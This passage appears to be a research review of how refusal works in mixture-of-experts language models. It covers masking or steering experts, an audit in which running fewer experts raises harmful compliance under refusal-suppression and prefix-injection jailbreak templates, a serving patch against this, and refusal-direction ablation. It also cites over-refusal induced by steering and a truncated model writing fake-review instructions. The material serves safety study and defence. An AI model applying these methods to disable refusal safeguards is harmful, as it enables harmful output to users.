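| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Qwen3-30B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 22 percentage points. Lai and colleagues call this a 22% drop, but the relative drop was 23.5%. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse more than quadrupled, from 6.4% to 28.4%.

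The result is less surprising than it looks. The twelve experts are only 0.2% of the model's 6,144, but Lai and colleagues picked them from among the most used. Each token passes through 384 experts, eight in each of 48 layers, and twelve experts picked at random would account for fewer than one of those 384 on average.

Disabling any 12 frequently used experts might disrupt refusal along with the model's other behaviour. The June 2025 version of the paper does not test this by masking 12 other experts that run about as often. The closest comparison is a run without the stability check, in which masking 15 experts lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points. Those 15 also ranked high on plain harmful requests, so heavy use alone probably does not explain the 22-point drop.

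The version of *SAFEx* published at NeurIPS 2025 concludes that safety behaviour is highly concentrated. I would make the narrower claim that a few experts have an outsized effect on refusal, since Qwen3-30B still refused 71.6% of the requests without them.

Lai and colleagues also argue that this dependence on a few experts makes mixture-of-experts models easier to jailbreak. Qwen3-30B lost 48.4 points under jailbreaks, while Qwen3-32B, which has no separate experts, lost 27.8. But Qwen3-32B uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters on every token, while Qwen3-30B uses about 3 billion, so the difference can't be attributed to experts alone.

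### How much routing changes on harmful prompts

A small study suggests that Mixtral 8x7B routes harmful and harmless prompts to mostly the same experts. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, ran ten prompts of each kind through the model and scored each of its 256 experts in two ways. The activation score is the share of a layer's selections that go to an expert. The gradient score measures how strongly a small change to the router's parameters for an expert would affect the model's prediction of the text.

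| | Shared | Favour harmless prompts | Favour harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 216 | 22 | 18 |
| Gradient score | 245 | 6 | 5 |

These counts depend on cut-offs that Siddiky chose after inspecting the data. When classified by activation, an expert counts as shared if its scores for the two groups differ by less than 0.05. The average score is 0.125, so an expert that receives 10% of a layer's selections on harmless prompts and 14% on harmful ones still counts as shared. Ten prompts per group are also too few to conclude much about harmful requests in general.

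The two scores rank the experts' importance differently. For an average harmful prompt, the 58 highest-ranked experts account for 80% of the total gradient score, but reaching 80% of the activation score takes 154. Selection is most uneven in layers 8 to 15 of 32, while the gradient score is highest in the last layers. Eight of the ten experts with the highest gradient scores on harmful prompts are also in the top ten on harmless prompts, compared with only three of the top ten by activation score. An expert can therefore be among the most influential on harmful prompts without being specific to them.

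Siddiky also disabled the five experts most associated with *harmless* prompts and sent the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 when the five were picked by activation, and from 34 to 22 when they were picked by gradient. If refusal came only from experts that harmful prompts activate more than harmless ones do, disabling the harmless-prompt experts should have made little difference.

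The result is weak evidence, though. The unmodified model refused 24 requests in one run and 34 in the other, a gap about as large as the effect. In the activation run, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The gradient run's split of 15 to 3 is harder to explain by chance, but Siddiky reports no comparison with five randomly chosen experts.

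GPT-OSS-20B at first seems to have more specialised experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) counted how often each expert ranked first in its layer over the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Most experts ranked first about equally often on both kinds of prompt, but a few did so much more often on one kind than the other.

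However, this model weights its four selected experts almost equally. The first-ranked expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, and the four receive about 15% of the softmax total, compared with 12.5% if the scores were uniform across all 32 experts. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four selected experts instead of only the first, most of the apparent specialisation disappeared.

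Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, find that routing mostly follows the topic of a request, and that safety behaviour can change with little change in routing. If so, a question about making a poison and a question about treating poisoning would go to mostly the same experts, and the difference between refusing and answering would arise largely inside those experts. Counting how often each expert is selected would then miss most of this difference.

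### How much of the effect one expert can carry

Marbut and colleagues started with a known intervention that alters a layer's output vector and makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. With this intervention, GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE answered between 66% and 94% of 100 harmful requests. The team then based the same kind of intervention on a single expert's output to see how much of the effect remained.

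The single-expert version reached an average of 78% of the full intervention's harmful compliance rate when the best expert could be chosen from different layers and token positions. It reached 54% when the expert had to come from the layer and position that worked best for the full intervention. Using all the experts in a layer gave similar results, 78% and 61% respectively.

The "free" search could choose experts from any layer, but only those whose routing differed enough between harmful and harmless prompts. It also had more candidates to choose from, which by itself favours a better result.

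Results differ greatly between models, which the averages do not show. The next table averages each model's results over three settings: no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a longer prompt with safety guidelines. The last column gives the unmodified model's score on the same scale, calculated from the published rates.

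| Model | One expert, free location | One expert, fixed location | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 46% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72% | 20% | 23% |
| OLMoE | 89% | 97% | 55% |

Intervening on a single Mixtral expert at the fixed location had no effect, since the model complied about as often without the intervention. OLMoE's high figures are partly due to how often it complies without intervention. Subtracting each model's normal compliance rate lowers the averages from 78% to about 73% for a free location and from 54% to about 45% for a fixed one.

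Some of the refusal signal also bypasses a layer's experts. The full intervention uses the layer's whole output, which includes contributions from attention and earlier layers. The fixed-location interventions reached 76% of the full effect on average with no system prompt, but less than half with a safety-related system prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals prompted by such instructions, while the experts store refusal behaviour learned in training. They did not isolate attention to test this.

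The experiment shows that one expert's output contains enough information to change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that this expert holds 78% of the model's refusal behaviour. Other experts may contain the same information, and if they do, deleting that one expert might change very little.

This kind of redundancy would explain another of the team's results. They compared experts picked for their routing differences with experts picked at random from the rest. The experts with large routing differences worked significantly better only in GPT-OSS-20B. In OLMoE, the best random expert exactly matched the best expert picked by routing in all three settings. In Mixtral with a system prompt, the random experts did better on average. The difference in how often an expert runs on harmful and harmless prompts was therefore a poor guide to whether its output could change refusal.

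Marbut and colleagues suggest how their findings could be reconciled with *SAFEx*. Their count covers the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it may pick out experts that detect harmful content rather than those that produce a refusal.

### Making a model refuse more

In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) paired each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, then compared how often each expert ran on the two responses. To make a model safer, they raised the router's scores for the experts most associated with refusals, so that the router favoured these experts for every token. They did this for between 5 and 20 experts, depending on the model, without retraining.

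The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe, before and after the change.

| Test | Qwen3-30B | Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-3.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT with a role-play jailbreak | 7 → 27 | 12 → 17 | 93 → 97 |
| TDC 2023 red-teaming prompts | 98 → 100 | 74 → 77 | 99 → 98 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 → 100 | 66 → 80 | 100 → 100 |
| AdvBench | 100 → 100 | 82 → 86 | 100 → 100 |

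The largest gain, 20 points, came from a test of 60 prompts, so it represents about 12 more safe responses. Even then, Qwen3-30B gave unsafe responses to nearly three quarters of the jailbreak prompts. Mixtral improved on all four tests, and Phi-3.5-MoE had little room to improve. GPT-OSS-120B could not improve because it already scored 100% on every test.

Fayyaz and colleagues report no increase in over-refusal. Every model complied with all 100 harmless instructions, such as a question about how to capture precious moments, before and after the change. These instructions are too easy to reveal a modest increase, and the team detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. The harder XSTest would have been more informative.

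These results show that making the router favour the chosen experts can cause more refusals, but not that a model needs those experts in order to refuse. The number of favoured experts also has to be compared with the number the model runs for each token. Mixtral runs only 64 experts per token across all its layers, so favouring 20 experts could change almost a third of its routed computation. In Qwen3-30B, the 15 favoured experts make up at most 4%.

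Fayyaz and colleagues also found that changes in the opposite direction weaken refusal. In Qwen3-30B, they changed several hundred experts, far more than the 12 in *SAFEx*. The two studies used different prompts and different measures of safety, so these numbers do not directly contradict each other. Still, the gap makes it hard to name a definite set of experts that refusal depends on.

### Bias across many experts

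Refusal may be unusual in responding to changes in so few experts. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, studied demographic bias in five models. They compared neutral sentences, such as one about a doctor examining a patient, with versions that add a demographic detail, such as the doctor being female. The added detail shifted the routing in all five models, but the shift was spread thinly over dozens of experts.

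The researchers then lowered the router's scores for the most sensitive experts and measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50% means no preference. Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B showed no significant change. DeepSeek-MoE's score fell from 53.7% to 51.7%, but this drop was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only OLMoE's bias score changed reliably, from 67.9% to 63.5%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 25.0% to 18.7%.

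Even OLMoE improved only in the probabilities it assigned to given sentences. Lee and Choi found no significant change in toxicity or stereotyping in the text that OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE generated.

Selecting experts with a method adapted from *SAFEx* lowered OLMoE's measured bias only from 67.9% to 67.7%, while selecting them at random lowered it to 64.5%. The number of experts mattered more than which ones were chosen. Changing the scores of the five most sensitive experts lowered measured bias by 0.3 points, while changing the scores of the top 100 lowered it by 5.0.

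Lee and Choi also masked groups of ten experts in OLMoE, this time with a random group for comparison.

| Masked experts | Change in bias measure | Change in TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most sensitive | −8.6 points | −6.3 points |
| Ten random | −3.6 points | −2.7 points |
| Ten least sensitive | −1.6 points | −0.3 points |

The experts most sensitive to demographic words are also important for answering factual questions, so removing one function damages the other. Masking ten random experts produced over 40% of the bias reduction that came from masking the ten most sensitive, so the whole 8.6-point reduction can't be credited to experts that specialise in demographic content. Some of the 22 points in *SAFEx* could also come from masking experts in general, rather than from the particular experts masked.

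Lee and Choi accept that refusal is localised and contrast bias with it, but they did not measure refusal themselves. Some of the apparent difference in concentration may come from the measures used. A small change can tip a borderline request from refusal to compliance, whereas most of the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs may not be close enough to flip.

### Would ordinary pruning remove these experts?

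None of these studies reports importance scores for the experts it links to refusal, so they don't test the claim about pruning. Still, there is reason to expect pruning to spare many of these experts. The control experts in *SAFEx* are, by definition, among the most used on plain harmful requests, and routing on harmless requests looked similar. If they are also heavily used on ordinary calibration data, pruning by frequency would keep them, unlike H.

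Lee and Choi's results for bias are similar. In all five models, the experts more sensitive to demographic words also tended to run more often, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.52. In OLMoE, a pruning method that preserved factual knowledge would probably preserve many of these experts too.

But heavy pruning could easily remove some of the experts involved in refusal. If importance scores were unrelated to refusal, deleting half the experts in Qwen3-30B would remove six of the 12 control experts on average, and the chance of keeping all 12 would be about 1 in 4,000. Even if only a quarter were deleted, the chance would be about 3%. All 12 would be likely to survive only if the scores strongly favoured them.

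Pruning could also do more damage than masking the same experts. When Lai and colleagues masked 12 experts, the other 6,132 were still available to replace them. Fayyaz and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B stays fluent even when the router can't select hundreds of its experts, and they suggest that similar experts take over. Deleting half of the model would also remove many of those substitutes.

*SAFEx* counts an expert's selection the same way whether the router ranks it first or eighth, but skipping depends on that rank. If a control expert in Qwen3-30B usually ranks seventh or eighth, frequency-based pruning might keep it, while truncation to six experts would switch it off for most of the tokens routed to it. In GPT-OSS-20B, where the four gate weights are nearly equal, skipping even the lowest-ranked expert removes almost a quarter of the gate mass.

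## Does running fewer experts weaken refusal?

Running fewer experts weakens refusal considerably in some models and strengthens it slightly in others. The main evidence is an audit that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues published in November 2026. They truncated nine models to about two thirds of their selected experts, the setting that Chen and colleagues recommend because it reduces accuracy only slightly. Under a jailbreak template that discourages refusal, the harmful compliance rate rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE and fell by 5.3 points in Moonlight-16B.

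### How the audit worked

The audit simulates an ordinary situation in which an operator turns on truncation because the accuracy tests look fine, and a user unaware of this sends a harmful request, perhaps inside a published jailbreak template.

Each model received the 472 harmful requests in three forms: alone, inside a refusal-suppression template that forbids apologies and disclaimers, and inside a prefix-injection template that dictates the opening words of the answer. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause differences between the original and truncated versions. Llama Guard 3 labelled every answer, and a classifier released with HarmBench served as a check.

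The comparison pairs the two models' responses to each request. Suppose the original model answers four of ten requests harmfully. The truncated model refuses one of those four but answers three that the original refused. Three requests have flipped from safe to harmful and one from harmful to safe, so harmful compliance has risen from 40% to 60%. With only four flips, this could easily be chance, since four tosses of a fair coin split three to one or more unevenly in 10 of 16 cases.

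For Qwen1.5-MoE under refusal suppression, 101 of the 472 responses flipped from safe to harmful and 14 flipped from harmful to safe, a net change of 87 that accounts for the 18.4-point rise. The original model complied with nearly half of these requests, so a change that favoured neither direction should have produced about as many flips each way. Rerunning the original model with the prompts in a different order flipped 9 responses to harmful and 11 to safe. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 101 to 14 would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ (exact McNemar test).

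Truncation also flipped 28 of Qwen1.5-MoE's answers to plain requests, compared with 9 in a rerun of the original model. The rate stayed at 7.6% because 14 answers flipped in each direction.

### Results at two thirds of the experts

The table gives the harmful compliance rate, in percent, before and after truncation. A dagger marks a change that is still significant after a correction for running 21 tests, three on each of seven models. The team added DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen2-57B later, and none of the changes in those two models would be significant even without the correction.

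| Model | Experts kept | Plain | Refusal suppression | Prefix injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 46.6 → 65.0† | 79.9 → 86.7† |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 3.4 → 2.8 | 24.2 → 33.7† | 30.9 → 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 12.3 → 15.7† | 43.6 → 50.2† | 45.3 → 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4 of 6 | 18.9 → 18.9 | 37.5 → 36.9 | 94.5 → 94.1 |
| Qwen2-57B | 6 of 8 | 3.6 → 4.0 | 45.3 → 47.7 | 60.6 → 63.6 |
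| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 8.7 → 9.5 | 41.7 → 42.6 | 58.5 → 65.3† |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 37.3 → 32.4† | 86.9 → 81.6† | 91.7 → 91.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 10.0 → 5.7† | 5.5 → 1.9† |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 6.6 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

Six of the 21 changes are significant rises and four are significant falls. On plain requests, seven of the nine models changed by less than one point. An operator who tested only plain requests would therefore have found nothing wrong with Qwen1.5-MoE or OLMoE.

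The result depends as much on the template as on the model. The team tried two more templates on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With the first, a role play, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate rose from 13.6% to 26.7%, about twice the rise under refusal suppression, while Qwen1.5-MoE's rate fell by 4.4 points. The second hides the request among unrelated tasks. With this template, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate barely changed when scored by Llama Guard 3 but rose by 7.8 points when scored by the HarmBench classifier.

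Qwen3-30B's improvement is hard to attribute to random disturbance. Under refusal suppression, the original model gave safe answers, including refusals, nine times out of ten, so a random disturbance could have made far more answers harmful than safe. Instead, 24 answers changed from harmful to safe and only 4 from safe to harmful. In *SAFEx*, disabling 12 chosen experts made an earlier release of this model refuse much less. If those experts also matter in the later release, they may usually rank in the top six and so survive this truncation, but the audit did not track individual experts.

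The team fixed its list of 21 tests after seeing results for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two of the three models with a significant rise in harmful compliance under refusal suppression. This is a weakness in the design, but a later experiment largely addresses it. The team collected 889 new requests from two other collections, AdvBench and CatQA, and wrote down the analysis before generating any answers. Under refusal suppression, truncation raised harmful compliance by 21.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 10.3 on OLMoE and 5.8 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, close to the original figures. The Qwen1.5-MoE result also held when the model sampled its answers at random, with rises of 16.5 to 17.6 points in three runs.

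### What human readers found

Some of the new harmful answers are serious. In one example, a bar owner wants to post ten fake bad reviews of a rival. The original Qwen1.5-MoE refuses, but the truncated version gives step-by-step instructions.

Many other answers are vague or unusable, and Llama Guard 3 usually labels those harmful too. Under refusal suppression, the first annotator labelled about 27% of the original Qwen1.5-MoE's answers clearly harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 46.6% harmful. After truncation, the figures were about 41% and 65.0%. Clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 19.1). Counting partial compliance as well, the rise was 17.0 points, close to the 18.4 points measured with Llama Guard 3.

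The 13.6-point rise is partly an extrapolation. The annotators read both answers to every request whose label had flipped, but to only 40 of the 357 requests whose label had stayed the same. For one of those 40, the first annotator found that the answer had changed from acceptable to clearly harmful. That request represents about ten similar ones in the full set, so it adds 2.2 points. The flipped requests alone give a rise of 11.4 points, still far more than chance would produce.

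The evidence from human annotators is weaker for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Clearly harmful answers rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.088), and the rise is significant only when partly compliant answers are included (4.7 points, p = 0.007). The annotators did not read OLMoE's answers. Qwen1.5-MoE is therefore the only model for which human readers have confirmed a rise in clearly harmful answers, although the two automated judges gave similar increases for OLMoE (9.5 and 8.3 points).

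### Renormalisation and heavier cuts

The three models that became less safe under refusal suppression do not renormalise their gate weights, so truncation lowers the total weight of their routed experts. The next table shows the change in harmful compliance under refusal suppression, in percentage points, as fewer experts run.

| Model | Renormalises | Two thirds kept | Half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
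| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | +18.4 | +22.2 |
| OLMoE | No | +9.5 | +36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | +6.6 | +13.3 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | No | −0.6 | +13.8 |
| Qwen2-57B | No | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | Yes | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | −4.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | −0.6 | +1.7 |

Harmful compliance rose significantly at some setting in all five models that do not renormalise. The evidence is weakest for Qwen2-57B, where the rise was 4.2 points with five of eight experts but only 2.8 points, which was not significant, with four. Heavier cuts also raised harmful compliance on plain requests. With half of the experts, the rise was about 5 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE and 10.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

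Among the four models that renormalise, only Qwen3-30B had a significant rise in harmful answers, and only when it ran two of its eight experts. At that setting the model barely worked, with its GSM8K score down from 92.7% to 3.1%. Llama Guard 3 measured a rise of 30.3 points on plain requests, but nearly half of the answers that flipped to harmful were mostly repeated phrases. The HarmBench classifier measured a rise of only 1.5 points. I would not count this as weaker refusal in any useful sense.

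The five models that do not renormalise are also the five oldest, so changes in how developers train models to refuse could also explain the difference between the two groups. An experiment on a single model is more informative. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cut Ling-lite-1.5, which renormalises, from six experts to four but left the remaining four at their original weights. Harmful compliance rose by 5.7 points, compared with 0.8 under the usual renormalisation, a significant difference (p = 0.0095). In the three affected models, lowering the gate weights while keeping every expert also raised harmful compliance, by 4.0 to 8.1 points.

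Leaving the weights at their earlier size is the correction Chen and Yao proposed for recovering accuracy after truncation, with k₂ set to the model's usual k. They tested it on other models, so the two results do not conflict. But an operator who adopts the correction because it helps on MMLU should check refusal separately.

Lost weight also can't explain why the affected models differ so much. Truncating Qwen1.5-MoE to three experts and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to five removes 12.5% of a layer's expert computation in each model, counting shared experts, and neither model renormalises. Yet harmful compliance rose by 18.4 points in one and by an insignificant 2.3 points in the other.

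### Other skipping methods

The audit also compared truncation with two dynamic rules on the three affected models. One was top-p routing, and the other was a threshold rule that compares each expert's gate weight with the first expert's. The team adjusted both rules to run about as many experts per generated token as truncation does. The last two columns of the table give changes in percentage points, with harmful compliance measured under refusal suppression.

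| Model | Rule | Experts at the last prompt token | GSM8K | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Truncation | 3 | −2.4 | +18.4 |
| | Threshold | 3.4 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| | Top-p | 2.4 | −7.9 | +30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Truncation | 4 | −1.5 | +6.6 |
| | Threshold | 4.1 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| | Top-p | 3.2 | −4.2 | +11.2 |
| OLMoE | Truncation | 6 | −2.7 | +9.5 |
| | Threshold | 7.2 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
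| | Top-p | 6.1 | −5.2 | +8.9 |

Top-p routing raised harmful compliance in all three models, while the threshold rule caused no significant rise in any of them. The rules run different numbers of experts at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, harmful compliance rose more under rules that ran fewer experts there. In OLMoE, truncation and top-p ran about the same number and had about the same effect. The average number of experts per generated token, which engineers usually report, would not have predicted these results.

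The threshold rule is safer here only because it skipped few experts where it mattered. An earlier calibration used text dominated by the jailbreak templates, and on ordinary requests OLMoE then ran 4.8 experts per generated token instead of the intended six. With that setting, harmful compliance rose by 15.0 points. Steimle and colleagues found the same kind of drift between calibration and use, so an operator could pass a refusal test at one level of skipping and then serve users at another.

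Top-p routing can also weaken refusal more than truncation does, even while running more experts. A lighter top-p setting kept about 3.5 of Qwen1.5-MoE's four active experts and still raised harmful compliance by 20.6 points.

The team reimplemented LExI, which sets a separate k for each layer, from its published description. The team tested it on a different set of 448 harmful requests, all under refusal suppression, and limited answers to 256 tokens, so the absolute rates are not comparable with those above. LExI removed between 17% and 22% of the routed experts' computation. Harmful compliance rose from 35.7% to 51.8% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 15.6% to 46.4% in OLMoE and from 51.3% to 67.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

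Removing more experts with LExI made Qwen1.5-MoE's rise smaller, which is the opposite of what truncation did:

| Qwen1.5-MoE | Routed experts removed | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| LExI | 17% | +16.1 points |
| LExI | 25% | +10.5 points |
| LExI | 42% | +2.9 points (not significant) |
| LExI | 50% | +2.2 points (not significant) |
| Truncation to three experts | 25% | +24.6 points |

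LExI searches for a new allocation at each budget, so the heavier cuts may have fallen on layers that matter less for refusal. Its allocations can be very uneven. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it left the first 20 mixture-of-experts layers untouched and cut the last five from six experts to one. Alternatively, the heavily reduced models may have written answers too poor to count as harmful. The audit gives no accuracy scores for these settings, which would help to separate the two explanations.

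ACE, Xu and colleagues' method that also considers each expert's strength, did not preserve refusal either. On the same 448 requests, skipping about a quarter of the selected experts raised Qwen1.5-MoE's rate by 9.2 percentage points, and skipping about half raised it by 21.0. OLMoE's rate rose by 2.5 points at the lighter setting, which was not significant after correction, and by 12.9 at the heavier one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was reliable enough to test only at a light setting that skips about 10%, where its rate rose from 53.1% to 57.1%.

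The team's version of ACE renormalised the remaining gate weights, scaling them up to their original total, so the routed experts lost no weight overall. Harmful compliance still rose, so in these models the choice of experts matters as well as their total weight. However, ACE does not officially support any of the three models, and the team had to adapt its code.

The audit did not test methods that share experts across a batch.

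### Lost accuracy does not explain the change

Loss of accuracy did not predict loss of refusals, as it should have if damaged models refused less simply because they did everything a little worse. When each model ran two thirds of its experts, Qwen1.5-MoE lost 0.6 points on MMLU and complied with far more harmful requests, while Qwen3-30B lost 1.8 points and complied with fewer. With half of its experts, Qwen3-30B lost 8 points on GSM8K, and its harmful compliance under refusal suppression fell further.

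The team also tested another way to run Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer computing resources. They used the developer's published 4-bit version, which stores the parameters at lower precision but keeps all four experts running. The table compares this version with truncation to three experts.

| Qwen1.5-MoE | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmful compliance, refusal suppression | Harmful compliance, prefix injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
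| Original | 58.2% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 79.9% |
| Three experts | 57.6% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 86.7% |
| 4-bit version | 56.7% | 55.7% | 38.1% | 68.9% |

The 4-bit version lost more accuracy on both tests but complied with fewer harmful requests under both templates. On plain requests, it was about as safe as the original. An accuracy loss of this size therefore does not always weaken Qwen1.5-MoE's refusal. This is only one control on one model, so it does not show that 4-bit storage generally makes models safer.

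A safety test that uses only plain requests can miss weakened refusal. The original Qwen1.5-MoE refused 97.0% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, and with three experts it still refused 95.5%. Those questions are plain requests, and the damage at this setting appears mainly under jailbreak templates.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model in the audit has 57 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. The three models with a clear rise under refusal suppression date from 2024 and January 2025. The nine models differ far too much for sampling error to explain, so their average would be a poor prediction for a tenth model.

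Chen and colleagues based their recommendation on nine models, and the audit covers four of them. Of those four, only DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a significant rise under refusal suppression, although Ling-lite-1.5 had one under prefix injection. Refusal in the other five, which include DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 26B, remains untested at this setting. The four-expert version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that autotrust recommends for production uses this setting.

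No independent team appears to have repeated the audit or published a contrary result yet. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite work on another shortcut in serving models, in which compressing a model's stored record of earlier tokens removed refusals with little loss of accuracy. That makes their own finding more plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a current model. Measuring that would take little compute, since the team generated and judged all 1,416 answers for one version of a model in minutes on a single graphics card.

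## Why does refusal change, and can the serving software prevent it?

In the three models whose refusals clearly weakened, most of the damage occurs while the model processes the prompt and chooses the first token of its answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore wrote SafeStart, a patch for vLLM that runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, then runs fewer. Under the refusal-suppression template, the patch removed nearly all of the rise in harmful compliance and kept most of the speedup.

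### The first token

Refusal training has its largest effect at the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model without separate experts, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has only learned to continue text will usually continue an apology with a refusal, so training can produce most refusals by making the apology more likely.

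Training can make unsafe tokens less likely further into the answer. A staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reduced their probability about three times as much in total as standard training did, and the effect was still strong 100 tokens into the answer.

If the opening of an answer usually determines whether a model refuses, skipping experts should affect refusal mainly by changing the opening. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared the answers of the original and truncated models token by token. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that truncation turned harmful under refusal suppression, 92 differed from the original model's answer at the first token. Answers that kept the same label typically diverged at about the tenth token, while two runs of the original model typically diverged at about the 36th.

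The team tested whether an early difference causes the harmful answer. The truncated model processed the prompt and produced one token, and then the original model reread the prompt and wrote the rest, with only that token carried over. This reproduced 91% of the rise from full truncation in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite it reproduced about half, but that rise was not significant (p = 0.077).

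The team also ran fewer experts in selected parts of the computation. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance under refusal suppression.

| Computed with fewer experts | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| Last prompt token and the whole answer | +9.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| Prompt except its last token, and the answer after eight tokens | +7.0 | +2.3 | +8.9 |
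| Answer after the first token | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

In the last row, these models write almost the whole answer with fewer experts and still refuse about as often as before. In OLMoE, nearly all of the rise comes from using fewer experts on the earlier prompt tokens, which contain the request and the template. Protecting only the end of the prompt would therefore prevent little of the rise in that model. In Qwen1.5-MoE, both parts of the prompt contribute to it.

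The last few prompt tokens are usually formatting markers that mark the start of the model's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harmful content are much clearer at such markers than in the words of an answer. These tokens also matter for following other instructions. In *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-30B for short answers and halved the number of experts used for every prompt token. The model still found most of the answers but wrote more words around them, which lowered its score by 3.4 points. Keeping all the experts for the last two prompt tokens reduced the loss to 1.1 points. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the sensitive tokens were among the first 32, where the instruction to answer briefly appears.

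### The refusal direction

The vectors inside a model differ systematically between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the average vector at a given layer and token position for harmful requests, and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

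The result is called the refusal direction. In 13 chat models without separate experts, removing this direction from the vectors stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that they could be dangerous. But a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although pushing a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

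Truncation moves the vector of the last prompt token along the refusal direction, towards the harmless side. The shift is 17% of the distance between the harmful and harmless averages in Qwen1.5-MoE and 12% in OLMoE. To test whether this shift causes the change in refusal, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues moved the vector back to its original position along that direction and let the truncated model choose the first token. The original model then wrote the rest. This cut the first-token rise by 97% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 15.5 points to 0.4. In OLMoE, it cut the rise by 71%, from 5.1 points to 1.5, but the confidence interval runs from 27% to 123%. Restoring the position along random directions did not help.

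The reverse experiment, which applied the same shift to the original model, gave a matching result. The shift reproduced the whole first-token rise in Qwen1.5-MoE and 75% of it in OLMoE. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the truncated first token had made the responses to 87 requests harmful. The shift made 64 of them harmful again, compared with 28 expected by chance.

The team also restored everything in the vector *except* its position along the refusal direction. This too removed most of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE, leaving 2.5 points. If only the direction mattered, the rise should have remained. The team points out that this edit is much stronger, because it resets the rest of the vector at every edited layer. A shift along the refusal direction is therefore enough to cause the change, but other parts of the vector may also contribute.

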